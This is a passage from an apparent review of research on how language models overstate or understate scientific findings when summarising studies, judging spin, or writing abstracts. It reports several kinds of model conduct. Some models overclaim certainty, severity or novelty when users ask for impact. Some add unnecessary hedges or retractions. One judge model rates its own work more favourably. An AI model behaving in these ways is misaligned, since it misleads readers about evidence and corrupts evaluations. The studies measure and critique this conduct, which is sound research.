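Wright and Augenstein compared the main conclusion of each press release with that of the paper's abstract. They labelled a press release as exaggerating the finding if its conclusion was at a higher level than the abstract's, and as downplaying it if the level was lower. Of 663 pairs, 144 press releases exaggerated the finding, 113 downplayed it and 406 kept the same level.

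Definitions of the scale's lowest level differ. Wright and Augenstein define level 0 as a statement that there is no relationship, while *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) defines it as the absence of any statement about one. The difference matters after an inconclusive trial, when "the calls don't work" is a bold claim that would get the lowest score. Raters need a separate flag for such claims.

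The scale also covers only certainty, so a researcher has to build similar scales for severity and novelty, for example from 0 for no claim to 3 for "devastating" or "the first ever".

With ratings in hand, the measures are simple. Let $r_i$ be the rated strength of claim $i$ and $w_i$ the strength of the warranted claim on the same point. The signed error is

$$e_i = r_i - w_i$$

so a positive value means overstatement. The share of inflated claims in a text with $n$ claims is

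$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[e_i > 0]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for each claim with a positive error and 0 for the rest. For record $k$, the paired difference between the two instructions is

$$D_k = \bar{e}_{k,\,\text{impact}} - \bar{e}_{k,\,\text{neutral}}$$

where each $\bar{e}$ is the average signed error under that instruction. The researcher averages $D_k$ over all the records, and should calculate the margin of error from the number of records, not the number of claims. Thirty summaries of one trial are good evidence about how a model treats that trial and weak evidence about how it treats trials in general.

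Reporting the share of understated claims is also useful, because an average can hide errors in opposite directions. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite scientific findings and added an instruction to preserve the original certainty. Increases and decreases in certainty then roughly balanced, so the average error would have looked very small, but the models still changed the certainty of about 40% of the findings.

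### An invented trial

Suppose researchers randomly assign 600 people with heart failure, 300 to weekly phone calls from a nurse and 300 to usual care. The trial, summaries and ratings in this example are invented. The primary outcome is hospital admission within six months. Forty-five patients in the call group are admitted (15%), compared with 54 in the usual-care group (18%). The admission rate is 3.0 percentage points lower with the calls, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9 points lower to 2.9 points higher.

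One of the five secondary outcomes is significant. Patients who got the calls felt slightly more confident about managing their medicines. With five independent outcomes, chance alone would produce at least one significant result 23% of the time, so this claim should be no stronger than "may". According to the record, nobody over 75 took part and two earlier trials tested similar calls.

A model might produce this under the neutral instruction:

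> Some people with heart failure need hospital care. This trial did not show that weekly phone calls from a nurse reduce admissions. Three fewer patients in every 100 went into hospital, which could be due to chance. The calls may make patients slightly more confident about their medicines. Nobody over 75 took part. The trial adds to two earlier ones.

And this when asked for impact:

> Without extra help, nearly one in five patients ended up in hospital within six months. A first-of-its-kind programme of nurse calls slashed that figure by a striking 17%. The calls gave patients confidence with their medicines, and they could help people with heart failure at any age.

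The 17% is correct arithmetic, since 15% is about 17% less than 18%. Raters might code the two summaries like this, with the signed error in brackets:

| Claim | Dimension | Warranted | Neutral | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often patients need hospital care | Severity | 2 | 1 (−1) | 2 (0) |
| Whether the calls reduce admissions | Certainty | 0 | 0 (0) | 3 (+3) |
| How large the difference is | Severity | 1 | 1 (0) | 3 (+2) |
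| Whether the calls raise confidence | Certainty | 2 | 2 (0) | 3 (+1) |
| Whether the calls help people over 75 | Certainty | 0 | 0 (0) | 2 (+2) |
| How new the programme is | Novelty | 1 | 1 (0) | 3 (+2) |

The neutral summary has an average signed error of −0.17 levels and no inflated claims. The impact summary has an average error of +1.67 levels, and five of its six claims (83%) are inflated. The paired difference is 1.83 levels. Averaging across dimensions is crude because a step in novelty may not equal a step in certainty, so a real study should also report each dimension separately.

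On the first claim, the request for impact made the summary more accurate, because "Some people need hospital care" understates a risk of nearly one in five. The paired difference includes this correction, so it measures what the instruction changed but can't show that the change was inflation without a comparison to the warranted level.

People will also disagree about the warranted levels. A team that follows GRADE's wording for low-certainty evidence might accept "the calls may slightly reduce admissions" and set the second claim's warranted level at 2 instead of 0. The average errors then fall to −0.50 and +1.33, but the paired difference is still 1.83, because the warranted level cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. The paired difference therefore doesn't depend on how strong a team judges the evidence to be, provided that both texts make the same claims.

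The paired difference also cancels out a rater's general strictness, up to a point. If a rater scored every claim one level too high, five of the six claims in the neutral summary would look inflated, which would be misleading. The paired difference would stay the same if the scale had room at the top, but most of the impact claims are already at 3 and can't go higher, so the difference would shrink to 1.17.

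### How well software detects spin

A modest study with 50 records, four instructions, ten runs and six claims per text would produce 12,000 claims to rate. Few teams can pay experts to rate that many, so teams have a strong incentive to use software instead.

Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, tried an indirect method on 250 cancer trials, 104 of which had missed their primary outcome. They gave a model only each abstract's conclusions and asked whether the trial had met its primary outcome, then asked again with the full abstract. If the model misjudges a failed trial from the conclusions but not from the full abstract, the conclusions are probably misleading. The best model, OpenAI's o1, had an F1 score of 0.93 from the conclusions and 0.97 from the title and abstract. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the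 share of "positive" answers that are right with the share of positive trials that the model finds.

The model made this mistake on ten failed trials. In six, the conclusions did not mention the primary outcome, one reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed up the primary and secondary outcomes. The other two were false alarms, because their conclusions clearly named the better treatment but the model misidentified the comparison treatment as the new one. The method would be easy to apply to model outputs, since a researcher could show a second model only the summary and ask whether the trial succeeded. This would catch an overstated result such as "slashed that figure", but not a claim of novelty such as "first-of-its-kind".

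In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of categories, and had it score 60 abstracts for spin four times each. The model identified all the abstracts with spin (100% sensitivity) and correctly classified 91% of the others (specificity). It then flagged 296 of 663 abstracts (44.6%) from leading psychiatry journals.

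The validation was probably easier than the real task because its 60 abstracts came from the 2014 experiment on expert readers, in which researchers had deliberately removed the spin from half of them. Most real abstracts are less clear-cut. Even if the error rates held, some of the flags would be false, so about 39% of the psychiatry abstracts would actually contain spin. The 43.5% rate among the trial abstracts is also far above the 16% median that Chiu and colleagues reported for the few comparable audits, which suggests that the model may flag too much.

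*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) addresses one part of spin detection, deciding whether a trial's planned and reported outcomes are the same. A tool for finding switched outcomes has to recognise that "glycaemic control" covers a blood sugar measurement called HbA1c, and that "systolic BP" is narrower than "blood pressure". A vote among three small open models reached an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 score of 0.78 on 2,496 pairs, but always answering "different" would already have given an accuracy of 0.79. Older language models that other researchers had trained for this task had F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.90, though on a version of the data that still contained duplicates. The open models had at most 8 billion parameters, so current frontier models may well do better.

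Exaggeration in press releases and news is harder to detect. The best of three methods that Wright and Augenstein trained to label pairs directly had an F1 score of 0.47. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared findings in papers with news stories and tweets on causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. Its best models scored between 0.56 and 0.58 on the first three. But the human annotators, who had degrees in relevant fields, agreed with each other at a kappa of only about 0.2, far below the 0.62 to 0.79 of the clinical audits. The clinical raters could consult a failed primary outcome and a table of results, while these annotators had only a sentence or two. This difference is a good reason to give every rater, human or not, the full evidence record.

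### How far to trust model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades or compares texts in place of a human rater. Model judges have known biases, which don't all skew results in the same direction.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models rate, on a scale from 0 to 3, how relevant passages were to a search query. The models rated 45% to 67% of passages higher than human assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. On average, their ratings were 0.46 to 0.90 points above the human ones. The models were about as confident in their wrong ratings as in their right ones, so discarding low-confidence ratings would not help. A judge that overrates relevance this much might also accept weak evidence as support for a claim, and so fail to detect that the claim is inflated.

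Other judges are too harsh. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) used pairs of model judges to score the seriousness of factual errors from 0 to 4. A manual audit found that 33.5% of the judges' 2.0 scores, which indicate a moderate error, were too high, compared with 13.7% for human raters. A judge like this would rate some slight overstatements as serious. A researcher can't tell which way to correct a judge's ratings without checking them against human ratings on the same task.

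Model judges agree much more on how to rank models than on how often those models overclaim. *K-Bench* (2026) ran nine models on 178 real requests from scientists and had three model judges assess every result. At least one judge flagged overclaiming in 54.4% of the runs, but all three did so in only 12.9%, so the estimated rate depends heavily on how many judges have to agree. Yet the three ranked the nine models almost identically. *K-Bench* used no human raters, so it can't show which judge's strictness is closest to an expert's. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge, but it rated its own work 0.83 points higher on a ten-point scale than its treatment of other models would predict, so a model should not grade its own summaries.

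All this favours the paired comparison, because a judge's consistent strictness affects both texts and mostly cancels out. A judge's reaction to style doesn't cancel out, because a request for impact changes the style. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that 22 models were more susceptible than human experts to spin in medical abstracts, although the models could generally recognise it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did. A judge swayed by the style of an impact summary will overrate the trial and so underestimate how much the summary inflates it.

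Judges seem to do better when they check one claim at a time against the source. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found that models overstated what related papers had established, but recognised most of these overstatements when asked to check the full texts separately. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scored claims in machine-learning papers from 0 to 1 for how far they went beyond the paper's own evidence. The scores agreed fairly well with those of two human evaluators (alpha of 0.62), but the evaluators checked only 30 claims.

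The most carefully checked judge here is the one Belem and colleagues used to compare certainty. They gave it the original and rewritten texts without labels, in both orders, and counted contradictory answers as ties. Both orders are necessary because, when Yu and colleagues swapped the order in the relevance study, the models gave contradictory answers on 24% to 45% of pairs. They were right on 85% to 93% of the rest. Belem and colleagues then had 129 people rate 240 pairs. The judge's ratings correlated with the consensus at 0.47, against 0.34 for the average person. The judge was therefore at least as good as a typical rater, but the raters agreed poorly with each other (an alpha of 0.25), so this is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

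### What existing studies leave untested

No published study appears to run the whole comparison, but Balani and Panda come closest. They wrote four fixed summaries of results, showing a real effect, a spurious effect, convincing evidence of no effect, and an inconclusive result from a small sample. A model analysed each summary 30 times under each of four instructions (neutral, honest, harshly critical and significance-seeking), producing 480 responses. A model judge then compared each response with a correct reading that the researchers had supplied.

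Pressure distorted the reports, but mostly towards too much doubt or a false claim of no effect rather than inflation. The judge found only 5 of the 480 responses more positive than the data allowed. When asked to find significance in the inconclusive result, the model got the conclusion wrong all 30 times, mostly by declaring that there was clearly no effect, a claim that scores 0 on the four-level scale. The harshly critical instruction led the model to cast doubt on the real effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none under the neutral instruction.

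This calls for caution because each kind of result had only one summary, so the 480 responses cover just four sets of evidence. The judge was also inconsistent. It flagged nearly every critical response about the real effect both for a wrong conclusion and for a slanted tone around an essentially correct conclusion. No human checked its ratings, the paper does not name the model, and the ratings apply to whole responses instead of single claims. The instructions also asked for an analysis addressed to the researcher. Someone who requests impact usually wants a text for other readers, and a model may behave differently when writing one.

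Other studies have some of the missing parts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) changed only the final instruction for each case, as a paired test should, but measured readers' decisions rather than whether the explanations were inflated. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) varied the persuasion instructions and checked the models' claims for accuracy, but the models had no fixed record to work from, so there was no list of warranted claims to compare theirs with. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) had models rewrite abstracts in different personas and a judge choose which of two abstracts overclaimed more, but the less inflated abstract can still go beyond the evidence.

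None of these designs measures what share of a model's claims about severity, certainty and novelty go beyond a fixed record when a user asks for impact. They also don't test whether adding "state nothing more strongly than the evidence supports" to a persuasive request would remove the inflation and keep the livelier writing, which is presumably what most users want.

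## Tests in which models summarise existing studies

A request for impact is responsible only for inflation that the model would not have produced anyway. Tests in which someone simply asks for a summary of a study provide this baseline. Some of the overstatement in a summary may come from the study itself, so it helps to split the signed error into two parts:

$$r - w = (a - w) + (r - a)$$

Here $r$ is the strength of the claim in the summary, $a$ is its strength in the original article, and $w$ is the strength the evidence warrants. The first bracket is the inflation already in the article, and the second is the inflation the model adds.

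Suppose the abstract of the failed insomnia trial includes the claim that the capsule "may lengthen sleep". This claim is at level 2 on the claim-strength scale, but the evidence warrants level 0. A model that copies the claim repeats the abstract's two-level overstatement without adding to it. If the model writes "the capsule lengthens sleep", it overstates the evidence by one more level. If it corrects the abstract by writing that the trial did not show an effect, the second bracket is −2.

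### Conclusions broader than the source

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured what models add. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles. Two coders marked a text as "generalised" if its conclusions contained any of these features:

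- a generic statement, which describes a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- the present tense, which turns what happened in one sample into what happens in general
- advice to act, such as a recommendation that doctors use a treatment

A third researcher, who didn't know where each text came from, applied the same criteria to 100 texts. Agreement was high, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95, probably because grammatical features are easier to identify than misleading emphasis.

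One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every extra healthy lifestyle choice lowers the risk. The coders classified this as a change of tense, but the summary also replaced an association with a definite causal claim, which is two levels higher on the claim-strength scale.

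In another case, a trial found that set weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarised the drug as an effective and safe option for such patients. The summary omitted the doses and the time limit, and added a claim about safety that was not in the trial's stated conclusion.

The clearest results come from 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of each newer model's 100 summaries had a generalised conclusion under each of three prompts. A dash marks a combination of model and prompt that the researchers did not test.

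| Model | Plain request | Asked to work step by step | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures leave out the 20 abstracts that were already generalised, which the table includes. DeepSeek had the lowest rate, when given the plain request, and Llama had the highest, when asked to avoid inaccuracies. Models also narrowed conclusions, but much less often. With the plain request, DeepSeek broadened 29 conclusions and narrowed 3.

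The general science journals gave the models less room to add anything, because 88 of those 100 abstracts already had a generalised conclusion.

Newer models mostly did worse. Under the plain request, the rise on the medical abstracts was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 for GPT-4 Turbo and 45 for ChatGPT-4o, but 21 for ChatGPT-4.5. Developers have since replaced all ten models, and because the trend had already reversed once, it is weak evidence of how their successors behave.

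Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is only weak evidence that the summaries were as cautious as the abstracts, since they contained 40 generalised conclusions and the abstracts contained 20. ChatGPT-4.5's summaries contained 41, which they report as a significant difference from the abstracts.

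The coding also has two limits. A single broad statement makes a summary "generalised", so the counts show how often models broadened a conclusion but not how far. And a conclusion broader than the source isn't always inflated, because other research may support it. In *Generics in science communication*, a later study by a team that included both researchers, DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its high ratings of generic claims by citing related findings or scientific consensus. But someone who asks for a summary of one trial will assume the trial itself showed what the summary concludes.

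### Comparison with human writers

People also overgeneralise, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new studies for other experts. The model summaries were significantly more likely than the original articles to contain generalised conclusions, while the expert summaries were not. The odds of a model summary containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times those of an expert summary (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

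The paper's phrase "nearly five times more likely" is easy to misread because it refers to odds, which grow faster than percentages. If 40% of the human summaries had a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the model summaries had one, which is less than twice the human share.

News coverage broadened the result further. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. But the comparison with human experts used 600 model summaries, none of them by Llama.

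Journal Watch authors have little reason to hype a study, so they set a demanding standard. Press officers are under more pressure to attract attention. *Can ChatGPT help science writers* (Eisenstadt, 2025) describes a trial that the press team of the journal *Science* began in December 2023. The team asked ChatGPT Plus to summarise papers it had already publicised, using three prompts that ranged from a general request to one based on the team's own template. The writer of each original press release rated the model's summaries, and the team concluded that the summaries did not meet its standards.

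*Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (The Last Word on Nothing, 2025), an interview with the trial's leader, describes a headline in which the model wrote that childhood obesity increases the risk of schizophrenia. The paper had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia. The model repeatedly confused correlation with causation. According to *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers*, it also overused "groundbreaking" and "novel", but stopped when the prompts addressed this. Inflated vocabulary may therefore be easier to fix than inflated causal claims.

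The trial is weak evidence of how often such errors happen, because the raters were comparing the model's text with their own and knew which was which. The team chose this design partly because a rater who hasn't read the paper won't notice, for example, that a summary doesn't mention that the study was in mice. Any test that relies on readers to spot missing limitations has this problem. The model has also been replaced many times since 2023.

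### Asking for accuracy

In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cautious. Asking models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

The researchers suggest that asking for accuracy may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Models may also have written longer summaries when asked for accuracy, which would have given them more chances to include a broad statement. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did help. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change this setting.

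Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the models of 2026, but *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* tested several of them on a related task, writing research reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one software agent searched the cited documents for support and another for limits and contradictions. A model then rated how far the conclusion went beyond what the agents found, from 1 (not at all) to 5.

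On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially too strong (a score of 3 or more) 27% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are rough because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags, but they suggest that newer models still overstate sources even when users don't ask for impact.

At least two of the models relied mostly on short extracts from search results. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The researchers therefore had both models write the reports again with the full documents, with instructions to match claims to the evidence, or with both. The table gives the share of conclusions that were materially too strong.

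| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination worked much better than either change alone, presumably because a model can't include a limitation it wasn't given. Removing the overconfident wording and adding the missing limits often left a conclusion's main point intact. This is encouraging for anyone who wants lively, accurate writing, though the reports were research syntheses, not persuasive texts.

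The failure of an accuracy prompt in the earlier tests, where the models were given the whole abstract, is harder to explain. Newer models may follow such instructions better, or "match your claims to the evidence" may be a more useful instruction than "avoid inaccuracies", since a broad claim does not always look inaccurate.

### When newer models say too little

Some recent models weaken claims when asked to check them. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT existed. When asked only to polish the text, the models added hardly any qualifications. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted almost none.

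GPT-6-astra retracted claims just as often when the prompt didn't mention reviewers and asked only for the paragraph to be made scientifically accurate. When it wrote discussion paragraphs from a bare list of a paper's methods and results, which is closer to summarising, every paragraph contained at least one qualification that the list did not support.

GPT-6-astra was often right to weaken the authors' claims. Two doctoral students compared 58 claims with the model's rewrites and the full papers. Both judged that the model had changed 48 of them, and they agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 unnecessary. The extra qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60, most of them written by GPT-6-astra, and both considered 36 redundant. Four other students found such rewrites harder to read than polished versions and thought the authors sounded less certain.

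The baseline differs between models, so a neutral summary from one can't serve as the baseline for another. It can also change with a few words in a supposedly neutral prompt. Models differ in how they judge evidence too. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which covers research on microbes and cancer, two Gemini 2.5 models tended to rate the strength of evidence slightly higher than experts did, while GPT-5 tended to rate it slightly lower.

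### Spin carried over from the source

A model that copied a spun abstract word for word would look perfectly faithful in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. *Caught in the Web of Words* examines the overstatement that models pick up from the abstract itself. The researchers gave 22 models the 30 pairs of spun and unspun cancer abstracts from the 2014 experiment on expert readers. The models answered the same questions as the experts, including how beneficial the treatment was likely to be on a scale from 0 to 10.

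The models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher on average when they read the spun version. For the experts, the gap was 0.71 points. All 22 models were more affected than the experts, including those that were good at recognising spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, could tell spun from unspun abstracts 97% of the time.

Some difference between responses to the spun and unspun versions may be justified. In one pair, the spun version left out two results that the unspun version included, one of which showed no significant difference between the treatments on another outcome. Someone who reads only the spun version therefore has less reason to doubt the treatment. But the experts read the same two versions, so the missing results can't explain why the models reacted much more strongly than the experts did.

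The researchers next asked the models to rewrite the abstracts for a ten-year-old. Three models then rated the treatments from these plain-language summaries alone. The gap between summaries of spun and unspun abstracts was 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points, depending on the rating model. These gaps are close to those for the original abstracts, so simplifying the text did not remove its spin. The paper does not establish whether simplifying added any. No people rated the summaries, so it is also unclear how much they would mislead a lay reader.

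Prompts could reduce the effect of spin. Telling a model whether the abstract contained spin narrowed the average gap in benefit ratings between spun and unspun abstracts from 3.38 to 1.94. Asking it to check for spin before rating narrowed the gap to 1.14, still above the experts' 0.71. With this second prompt, GPT-4o Mini rated one spun abstract 4 and the unspun version 2, down from 7 and 3. The researchers tested these prompts only on ratings, so it is unknown whether they would also make summaries less misleading.

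A second test used 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and GPT-4o wrote the unspun versions. The gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, perhaps because GPT-4o removed less of the spin than the human editors had. Telling models whether each abstract was spun nearly halved the gap, but letting them rely on their own judgments about spin made no difference. All 22 models date from about 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for current models.

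An abstract can mislead even without clinical spin. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open model from OpenAI to rate the strength of each paper's main claim separately in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the model tended to rate the claim as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A model without access to the full text may therefore overstate a finding while summarising the abstract accurately, and checking the summary only against the abstract would not reveal the overstatement.

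### Summaries tailored to one reader

Models can tailor a plain-language summary to what a particular reader knows. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. Fifty people without medical training each read expert-written summaries of three studies. For three other studies, they asked a chatbot questions about the abstract, then read a summary that GPT-5.2 had tailored to those questions. Their comprehension scores averaged 9.83 with the tailored summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones, with a confidence interval for the difference from 0.21 to 1.39.

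Something other than tailoring may explain the difference. Participants had discussed the study with the chatbot before they read the tailored summary, and they always read the expert summaries first. Chan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people understood human-written summaries better than model-written ones, even though they rated the two similarly.

In a separate test of accuracy, five models wrote summaries with and without information about the reader. All five were less accurate with the information, whichever of six methods the researchers used to supply it. For GPT-5.2, the share of simplified claims that the abstract supported fell from 97.6% to 95.2% when the model received a list of facts about the reader, and to 92.3% when it received the same facts as a life story.

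The larger drop was in the background explanations that models add for unfamiliar ideas. With the list of facts, the share that a model judge could confirm from five extracts of medical literature fell from 64% to 51%. The other 49% aren't all errors, because an explanation can be true without appearing in five extracts. But the fall suggests that tailoring leads models to add material that is harder to verify.

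There is thus some evidence that tailoring summaries makes them clearer but less accurate, although the comparison was with the models' own untailored summaries, not the experts'. The comparison also included unsupported claims of every kind, which do not necessarily make a finding sound more serious, certain or new. Readers are unlikely to notice the loss of accuracy. Participants rated the tailored summaries as more faithful to the research than the expert ones (4.28 against 4.05 out of 5), and their ratings of a summary's quality were almost unrelated to how well they understood it.

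## Claims of novelty and significance in research writing

A claim that a study is new or important is harder to check than a summary of the study, because it also depends on what everyone else has published. Authors have good reasons to make such claims boldly. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, received over 10,000 submissions for 2025 and close to 20,000 for 2026, and many people who come across one of these papers will read only its abstract.

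### The same results in 30 voices

An abstract may sound bold because the result is strong, so in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li varied the wording while keeping the results fixed. They had a model extract the methods and results, without the surrounding narrative, from 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. A model then used these extracts to write 30 new abstracts for each paper, each in the voice of a different persona. One persona was a mid-career academic who had faced harsh reviews and avoided strong conclusions. Another was a researcher at a large technology company who emphasised practical impact. Others borrowed the names of well-known researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li.

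Some of these prompts came close to plainly asking for impact, with directions such as "enthusiastic and results-driven", but every prompt also told the model to keep an academic style and not to be "too promotional". The results may therefore underestimate how much models would exaggerate if a user simply asked them to make a paper sound important.

A model judge, GPT-4o, then read pairs of abstracts for the same paper and picked the one with the stronger and more sensational claims. To turn these choices into scores, Qiu and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much as chess ratings do. It gives each persona a strength $\pi$, and the chance that the judge picks persona A's abstract over persona B's is

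$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

The researchers collected 8,700 choices between personas, 20 for each possible pair, and fitted a strength $\pi$ for each persona to make those choices as likely as possible. A persona's score is the logarithm of its strength, $s = \log \pi$.

They also ran the method on their own paper, which reports that boldly worded papers get more attention. Two of the resulting abstracts describe this finding differently:

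| Persona | How the abstract describes the finding | Persona's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-career academic | Bold wording is "positively associated with downstream attention" | −3.93 |
| Assistant professor at a top university | Style "exerts measurable influence on research visibility" | 0.59 |

The strengths are $e^{-3.93} \approx 0.02$ and $e^{0.59} \approx 1.80$. The formula predicts that the judge will pick the assistant professor's abstract $1.80 / (1.80 + 0.02)$, or about 99%, of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring persona would win 73% of the time, and personas with equal scores would each win half the time.

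The researchers compared each human-written abstract with its 30 rewrites to place it on this scale. The most cautious persona's rewrites won 14% of these comparisons and the most assertive persona's won 94%. Two-thirds of the personas scored higher than the human-written abstracts, and the researchers found it much harder to get cautious abstracts from the model than bold ones. The two-thirds figure depends on which personas they chose, but it suggests that models lean towards bold claims even when told not to be too promotional. The judge's choice of the stronger claim matched the majority vote of people with computer science degrees in 88% of 69 comparisons.

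### Bolder abstracts after 2023

The average score of the submitted abstracts fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. To see whether writing tools were responsible, Qiu and colleagues sorted 2,000 submissions from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by score. They used an existing statistical method to estimate how much of each group's text came from a language model. The estimate was 9.0% for the most cautious group and 20.9% for the boldest.

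The method seems unlikely to have mistaken bold human writing for a model's, because its estimate for submissions from 2017 to 2023 was below 1% in every group, including the boldest.

The researchers write in their abstract that the rise is "largely driven by" model-assisted writing. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because authors who are keen to promote their work may also be keener to use a model. Abstracts in applied fields such as computer vision are also bolder than those in theoretical fields, and people in applied fields may use models more. Still, the personas leaned towards bold claims, so it is plausible that models caused part of the rise.

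Bold wording may also bring more citations. Papers whose wording scored one point higher had about 25 more citations, after adjusting for the reviewers' ratings, the year and the field. For comparison, papers whose average reviewer rating was one point higher had about 89 more. The wording had almost no correlation with the ratings, perhaps because reviewers read the whole paper. These are also correlations, but they help explain why an author might ask a model for impact.

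### Strong wording can be accurate

The Bradley-Terry score measures how strong an abstract's wording is compared with other descriptions of the same results, not whether its claims are true. The judge saw only the two abstracts being compared, so it could not have noticed if one exaggerated or invented a result. The score also doesn't show how strong a claim the results justify. If a paper solved a famous problem, the boldest of its 30 abstracts might be accurate and the other 29 too modest.

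The study in the example above was observational, so it supports "positively associated" but not "exerts measurable influence," which is a causal claim softened only by the word "suggest" earlier in the sentence. A reader can't tell this from the score alone and has to know the evidence.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to measure inflation more directly by giving a model each original abstract with the paper's methods and results, and asking it to rate overclaiming from 1 to 10. Most ratings were 2 or 3. This could mean most authors exaggerate only a little, or that the model was bad at noticing exaggeration. The human raters compared pairs of abstracts, so they did not test these ratings.

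The score also combines several kinds of boldness into one number. The researchers define a stronger style as one that generalises more widely, stresses the difficulty of the problem, and emphasises novelty and impact. The rise after 2023 could therefore come from any of these, so claims of novelty need a separate test.

### Why novelty is hard to check

A claim of novelty is false if even one earlier paper contains the same idea. Checking the claim means searching the published literature and recognising the idea even when it is worded differently. Many systems that generate research ideas include an automatic novelty check. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audited seven of these checks.

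The researchers first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise recent machine-learning papers as new research proposals. The mildest disguise changed little more than the voice, while the most thorough rebuilt the argument from a different starting point. Each check compared a proposal with a list of up to 20 papers. The correct result was to reject the proposal when the list included the original paper and to accept it when the researchers had removed the original.

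They also collected 400 model-generated ideas that matched nothing on a list of earlier papers but included a contribution that human researchers later published. A good check should accept these too. The table shows four of the existing checks, including one by Si and colleagues, and ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues built.

| Novelty check | Rejected with the original on the list (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
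|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check by Si and colleagues rejected almost every idea, so it caught all the copies. AutoResearchClaw, which compares wording, never rejected a new idea but missed most of the copies. Neither check would help an author much in deciding whether to use the word "novel" in the abstract.

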